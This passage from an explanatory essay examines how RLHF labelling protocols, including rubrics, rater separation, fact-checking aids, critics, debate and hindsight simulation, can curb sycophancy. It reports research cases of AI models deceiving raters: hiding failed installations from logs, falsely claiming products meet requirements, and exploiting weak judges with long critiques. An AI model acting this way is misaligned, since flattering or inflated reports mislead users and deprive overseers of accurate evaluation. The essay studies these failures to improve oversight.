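Cheng presents no new experiments. Some of the evidence cited comes from training methods that penalise wrong answers to maths problems, where a program can check the result. Cheng cites KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad, but KTO was one of the methods that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. Cheng also cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences, but in their tests Claude 1.3 backed down far more often than GPT-4 when challenged.

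The larger problem is that tone also sways people who are asked to find errors, as it did Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. An answer can also avoid every listed error by being useless, for example by declining to discuss investments. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences, and would use negative labels for safety, accuracy and logic. This division is sensible as long as raters can recognise the errors.

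Cheng also claims that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy. This is right about more data of the same kind, because more labels from raters who like agreement only measure that preference more precisely. But a developer can also change which pairs raters compare. If the agreeing answer is always the more accurate one, no number of labels can show whether raters preferred agreement or accuracy. Adding pairs where the agreeing answer is wrong, and pairs where both answers are equally accurate, lets the developer estimate the two preferences separately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest balancing valid and invalid claims before training.

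Experiments also count against the strong form of the claim. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced some biases in reward models by adding edited pairs to the training data, though the effect on sycophancy was unclear. Blank and colleagues used swapped pairs to almost stop OLMo 3 from giving in to objections, but the model may simply have become more likely to reject objections even when they were correct.

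Raters did not judge the altered pairs in either experiment. If raters prefer agreement even when it is the only difference between two answers, rearranging the pairs will reveal the bias but won't supply better labels, which would have to come from experts or known facts.

### Separating the person who writes from the person who judges

Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues call the second reason self-agreement. Its effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so they conjecture that having someone else judge them would produce less sycophantic reward models and policies.

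A calculation shows when this would help. Suppose people who believe in the 30% return pick the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else picks it 30% of the time. When the believing user judges, the agreeing answer has an 80% chance. If one in five independent raters shares the belief, the chance falls to

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

and raters now favour the correction. But if seven in ten raters share the belief, the agreeing answer still wins 65% of the time. Separation should therefore work best for mistakes peculiar to one user, and least well for common misconceptions.

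No direct test of the conjecture appears to have been published, and the existing comparisons are hard to interpret. Chatbot Arena voters and Anthropic's workers both judged answers to their own messages, but only the Arena voters strongly preferred agreement on invalid moral claims, so writing the prompt evidently isn't enough to make raters strongly prefer agreement.

The Community Alignment dataset could provide a better comparison, because its raters judged answers both to prompts set by the researchers and to prompts the raters had written themselves (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). A researcher could check whether the same person has a stronger preference for answers that agree with them when the prompt is their own. The comparison would have to use only the opening messages, because raters wrote all the later ones. The two sets of prompts may also cover different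 subjects. A cleaner experiment would have the prompt's writer and a stranger judge the same answers, but this would double the number of labels.

Even if separation works, a stranger may not know which facts matter to the user. For example, someone with a secure pension needs different advice about the restaurant than someone about to retire without one.

### A labelling task for the restaurant question

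A developer could combine several of these protocols. The raters would not be the people who wrote the prompts, and they would answer the questions in this order:

1. With one answer on the screen, which of its claims are false or unsupported?
2. Does it tell the user what to find out before investing? (Yes, partly or no)
3. The same two questions for the other answer, with a random choice of which comes first.
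4. With both answers on the screen, which leaves the user better able to decide? (Much better, slightly better or a tie)
5. Which answer is friendlier? (Either one or a tie)

Raters mark errors first because, when crowdworkers marked errors before scoring, their overall scores followed those errors more closely. Raters judge friendliness last so that the question doesn't draw their attention to tone earlier. If a rater marks the 30% return as unsupported but still prefers the warm answer, another rater should judge the pair.

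The control pair would present the questioning answer in two tones. The plain version makes its three points directly. The warm version first says that it is kind to want to help a friend, then makes the same points more gently. It doesn't call the plan excellent, because that would add a claim.

A pair with a known answer could test the arithmetic of compound growth. One answer correctly says that money growing at 30% a year doubles in a little over two and a half years, and the other says it doubles in 18 months. The wrong answer should be warmer in half of these pairs and plainer in the other half, so that raters can't pass by always choosing or always avoiding the warmer answer.

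The developer should fix the rules for discarding labels before collecting any.

| Check | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Pair shown again in reverse order | The choice changes | Record a tie |
| 20 pairs with known answers | More than 4 wrong | Discard all of that rater's labels from the batch |
| Control pairs | Either choice | Keep the label and use it to estimate the tilt |
| Ordinary pairs | The rater disagrees with the majority | Keep the label |

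A rater who guessed at random would pass the known-answer check 0.6% of the time, while one who is right 95% of the time would pass it 99.7% of the time. Disagreeing with the majority is not a reason to discard a label, because the tone may have misled the majority.

For a rater who judges 1,000 ordinary pairs, adding 100 repeats, 100 control pairs and 20 known-answer pairs would mean 22% more judgments. The extra questions would add much more, so a developer might ask all five only on prompts where a pleasing answer could harm the user. Even then, raters could mark the 30% return as unsupported but couldn't say whether it was realistic, because they wouldn't have seen the restaurant's accounts.

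## Labelling protocols that give raters evidence, critiques or hindsight

Asking raters better questions can't make up for missing facts, such as the restaurant's accounts, so some protocols give raters more information. This can include sources to check, another model's objections, or a simulation of what happens when the user follows the advice.

### Why missing information rewards a good appearance

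Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a model when raters see only part of what it did. They assume that raters care about the true outcome and reason sensibly about what they can't see. A rater considers each outcome that could lie behind the visible record, and values the record at

apparent value = sum of (probability the rater gives an outcome × true value of that outcome)

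Standard RLHF treats raters as if they had seen everything, so the reward model learns how good a response appears to them, and the policy learns to maximise that appearance.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install a package called CUDA, while the rater sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1 point to the user, CUDA is worth another 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages. Suppose hiding a failure takes away 1 more point from the user.

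A failure that appears in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4. If the assistant hides the failure, the true value is −5, but the log looks the same as if it had stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1. A rater who thinks the two explanations equally likely values the log at

0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2

Raters would therefore prefer the log that hides a failure to the one that shows a failure, although the hidden failure is worse for the user. They would prefer the log that shows a failure only if they were more than 83% sure that the assistant had hidden one in the other log.

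Raters this suspicious also think an assistant is hiding something when it sensibly stops after installing the drivers. Training can therefore teach it to attempt a further installation that will probably fail, just to keep the log from looking suspicious. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means accepting a worse outcome to make a better impression. They call hiding a failed installation deceptive inflation, which means making results look better than they are.

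They prove that if a trained policy is worse than the best one but looks better to raters, it must show at least one of these faults. The gap between a policy's apparent and true value equals the amount by which raters overestimate it minus the amount by which they underestimate it. The trained policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less than they do the best policy. The proof assumes that the same events always leave the same visible record.

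A second answer doesn't solve this problem if both answers leave out the same fact. Suppose the assistant searches the web, learns that suppliers are suing the restaurant over unpaid bills, and doesn't mention it. To the rater, the answer looks just like one from an assistant whose search found nothing.

Developers could instead correct for what raters believe about the missing information. In simulations of four small cases, standard RLHF always led to the wrong action, while Lang and colleagues' correction led to the right one in three of the four. But to apply the correction, developers must know those beliefs in advance, which is unrealistic for a question about someone's savings. When the missing information is available, giving it to raters is simpler.

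### Search results and quotations for fact-checkers

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this kind of help at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, with high-quality labels marking each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. Online raters who could search the web were right 75.1% of the time. An AI checker that searched the web, picked out quotations and reasoned about them before giving a verdict was right 87.7% of the time.

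On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, its verdicts were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of human raters. The researchers then showed different parts of the checker's output to separate groups of raters.

On these hard sentences, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with the search results and quotations. The quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

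Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the verdict was right. But they were significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. The researchers had warned raters in several places that the checker could be mistaken. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same risk, that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

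Even the quotations stopped helping as raters gained practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations now made no significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing raters the checker's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than unaided raters. A developer who tests a form of help once, on new raters, could keep using it after it has become harmful.

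Checking also takes far longer than most labelling projects allow. In the first round, raters completed about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. At that pace, a ten-sentence answer would take 24 minutes. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers spent less than three minutes on a pair of whole answers.

The raters judged one sentence at a time, so the study can't show whether better fact-checking would make them choose an accurate answer over a more pleasing one. In the restaurant example, a rater could look up how soon new restaurants usually pay their investors, and a quotation on this would show what the warm answer leaves out.

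### Critics that list flaws

Raters can also use a model's critiques to find flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and then rated critiques of it. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found one or merely sounded thorough.

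CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers.

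Part of this difference probably comes from the critic picking out worse answers, since people reviewed only the answers it had criticised. Some reviewers may also have accepted false criticisms. McAleese and colleagues did not train an assistant on the improved labels, and they warn that critics could introduce their own consistent biases.

A critic has to be better at evaluating answers than the judge it helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judgments in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked the answers less often once they had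 the critic's opinion to summarise. A single critique helped about as much as a longer exchange and would be cheaper.

The clearest evidence on training comes from the maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a model learned to exploit a weaker judge. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against each solution, accuracy peaked at about 75%, compared with 73% without a critic, and stayed near its peak for longer. But in early runs with no length limit, the critic won almost every case by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for explanation.

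A critic trained to win can therefore use surface cues too. For the restaurant answers, it could help the rater by pointing out that the warm answer gives no source for the 30% figure, but it might also do harm by persuading the rater that the questioning answer insults the user's friend.

### Two models arguing opposite sides

In a debate, each side can answer the other's criticisms before a judge decides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Two models that could read the story argued for different answers, and a tool marked the quotations that matched the text. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% with no help.

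Khan and colleagues also used best-of-N to select more persuasive arguments. This made model judges more accurate after debates but less accurate after hearing a single adviser. Ordinary preference training is closer to the single adviser, because nobody in the conversation has a reason to object. However, the judges depended on the debaters for every fact about the story, and Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate shrinks when judges can read the text themselves.

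Two later studies tested debates on people who already had beliefs about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they heard a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence in their wrong answers rose by 20.0% with the single adviser and by 9.9% with the debate.

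In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides on lesser-known scientific and technological topics. About half the human judges started with a false general belief about their topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

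The improvement is encouraging, but the debate group started well below the other group. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, and with so few, a final difference of 9 points could be due to chance. After a debate, people were still wrong more than 40% of the time, on questions where guessing would be wrong half the time.

Results for model judges were mixed. When the researchers gave the models no beliefs to adopt, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that a protocol that helps people may not help the models that replace them.

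An ordinary pair of answers is a poor substitute for a debate, because neither answer responds to the other. If both answers about the restaurant assume the 30% figure is correct, choosing between them doesn't prompt the rater to question it. A critic reviewing either answer would have a reason to question the figure.

### Judging advice after its consequences

Raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so they must predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort their prediction. Sharma and colleagues, in their study of Claude conversations, note that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences and may miss users' long-term interests. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing raters simulated consequences of the advice before they judge it.

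Their main experiment uses an online shop where the chatbot can see the details of three products and the customer can't. It works as follows:

1. A customer asks about the products, for example whether any of the televisions has 8K resolution.
2. After reading the chatbot's replies, the customer buys a product or leaves.
3. A simulator reports the result, such as that the television does not have 8K resolution.
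4. A rater who knows the results compares two such episodes and picks the better one.

Training then uses these choices as usual, so the method keeps the paired format and changes only the information given to the rater. The language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, the simulator and the rater.

The researchers scored each purchase by its real value to the customer. A product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

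A small Llama 2 chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for customer satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. Training with hindsight ratings instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the purchase score to 0.18. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products met requirements they didn't meet, which is deceptive inflation in Lang and colleagues' sense.

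Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with a Llama 3 chatbot trained in one of the two ways. People rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
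| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same at the end of the chat, although one had given much worse advice. A thumbs rating collected then would not have shown the difference.

This is good evidence that people can't always detect bad advice when they receive it. It is weaker evidence about how people label responses, because the participants tested finished chatbots and a model supplied all the training labels. The researchers also gave each participant a requirement, so every purchase was either suitable or unsuitable. Advice about money or family can seldom be classified that way.

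People who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't regret missing a good product. Hindsight of this kind could make a chatbot too cautious. If the questioning answer persuaded the user to stay out of a restaurant that later thrived, the rater would also need to see that outcome.

### When the simulated outcome is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can be useful even if it makes mistakes, provided the chatbot's answer doesn't influence those mistakes. The chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes, because they don't affect the simulator's output. One way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. If the instructions included the warm answer, the simulator might treat the 30% return as a fact.

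They tested a weaker simulator by using the small Llama 2 model instead of the 70-billion-parameter model. Its simulations were less accurate, but purchases still scored 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings. That is reassuring for a shop, where the simulator mainly has to report whether a product has a certain feature, but predicting a restaurant's future is much harder.

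Suppose the warm answer leads the user to invest and the questioning answer leads them to keep their savings. Investing is worth 1 if the restaurant succeeds and −2 if it fails, and keeping the savings is worth 0. If the true chance of success is 40%, the investment is worth

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.8

on average, and the questioning answer is better. But if the simulator puts the chance at 80%, the investment appears to be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. Raters who trust the simulation will reward the warm answer, and running more simulations won't correct the mistake. The chatbot can't manipulate this simulator, but it still learns to give optimistic advice.

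An accurate simulator can also lead to bad labels if each rater sees only one outcome. Suppose the investment has a 90% chance of a modest profit and a 10% chance of wiping out the user's savings. If 100 raters each see one simulated outcome, about 90 of them will see a profit and may pick the warm answer. Their choices will reflect how often the investment fails but not how much the user loses when it does. Showing each rater ten outcomes, including the one where the user loses everything, would let them weigh the size of the loss.

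Developers could instead ask real users to rate responses months later, but many wouldn't reply. Delayed ratings would also miss harm that users never recognise, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude conversations did.

### Effects on flattery, confidence and warmth

None of these studies varied an answer's praise, confidence or warmth while keeping its content the same, so the table lists the plausible effect and main weakness of each kind of help.

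| Surface cue | Evidence | Criticism | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Exposes praise for a false claim, but not praise for a poor decision | Can point out that the praise has no basis, but the critic may flatter the rater | Shows the result of a decision the answer praised, if the user acted on it |
| Confidence | Lets raters check firm statements, if sources exist | Can identify claims stated too firmly, but may sound too sure itself | Reveals failed predictions, though one failure may be bad luck |
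| Warmth | Has little to check | Can separate kindness from approval | Misses slow effects, such as relying on an assistant instead of friends |

Evidence should work best against confidence, because raters can use sources to check whether a firm statement is true. Some human research suggests that hindsight also counters it. In Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment, after learning the right answers, people turned against advisers who had been confident and wrong. Those answers were available within moments, whereas the restaurant might take years to fail.

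Evidence is less useful against flattery in personal advice. A source can confirm that a user left their sister out of a party, but it can't establish whether that was fair. A critic could add the sister's point of view. The validating AI in Cheng and colleagues' live chats seldom mentioned the other person's point of view. Hindsight could show how the sister reacts to a message that blames her, but the simulator would have to invent her reaction.

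Hindsight training apparently did little to reduce sycophancy in the one available measurement. Liang and colleagues measured how much their chatbots' answers shifted when a user's stated preferences changed. The score was 68.5% before training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training with hindsight. Hindsight training had a much larger effect on shopping advice, where the chatbot learned not to invent product features.

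### Combinations that researchers have tested

Evidence and criticism worked well together in Khan and colleagues' debates, where judges could see which quotations were real. But Jain and colleagues found no such benefit when they showed fact-checkers a full argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These raters were no more accurate than unaided ones, and significantly less accurate than raters who saw only the search results and quotations. The raters shown both arguments may have ignored them.

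The difference may come from what the judges could find out for themselves. Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't read the story, so the debate gave them facts they had no other way to get. Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web, and they also saw a single exchange in which neither side answered the other.

Jain and colleagues had more success dividing the work between the checker and people. They accepted the checker's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise used a majority vote of people who had seen its quotations. This method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% for people without help and 87.7% for the checker alone.

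Criticism also helps when judgments are combined by vote. Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments into group votes, whose accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. Discussion among the human judges after a debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

No published study appears to have combined hindsight with evidence or critiques, or to have tested whether any of these aids works better when raters compare pairs than when they score responses separately. Rubrics and separate questions would be easy to combine with all three aids, since they change what raters decide rather than what they know.

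For the restaurant question, a developer could have raters record a choice before seeing any help. Research that Jain and colleagues cite suggests people rely less on wrong AI advice if they decide for themselves first. The raters would then see figures on how new restaurants perform, a short critique of each answer, and ten simulated outcomes for each decision, and could change their choice after each step. Some pairs should include a false critique or an overly optimistic simulation, so the developer can measure how often the help misleads raters.
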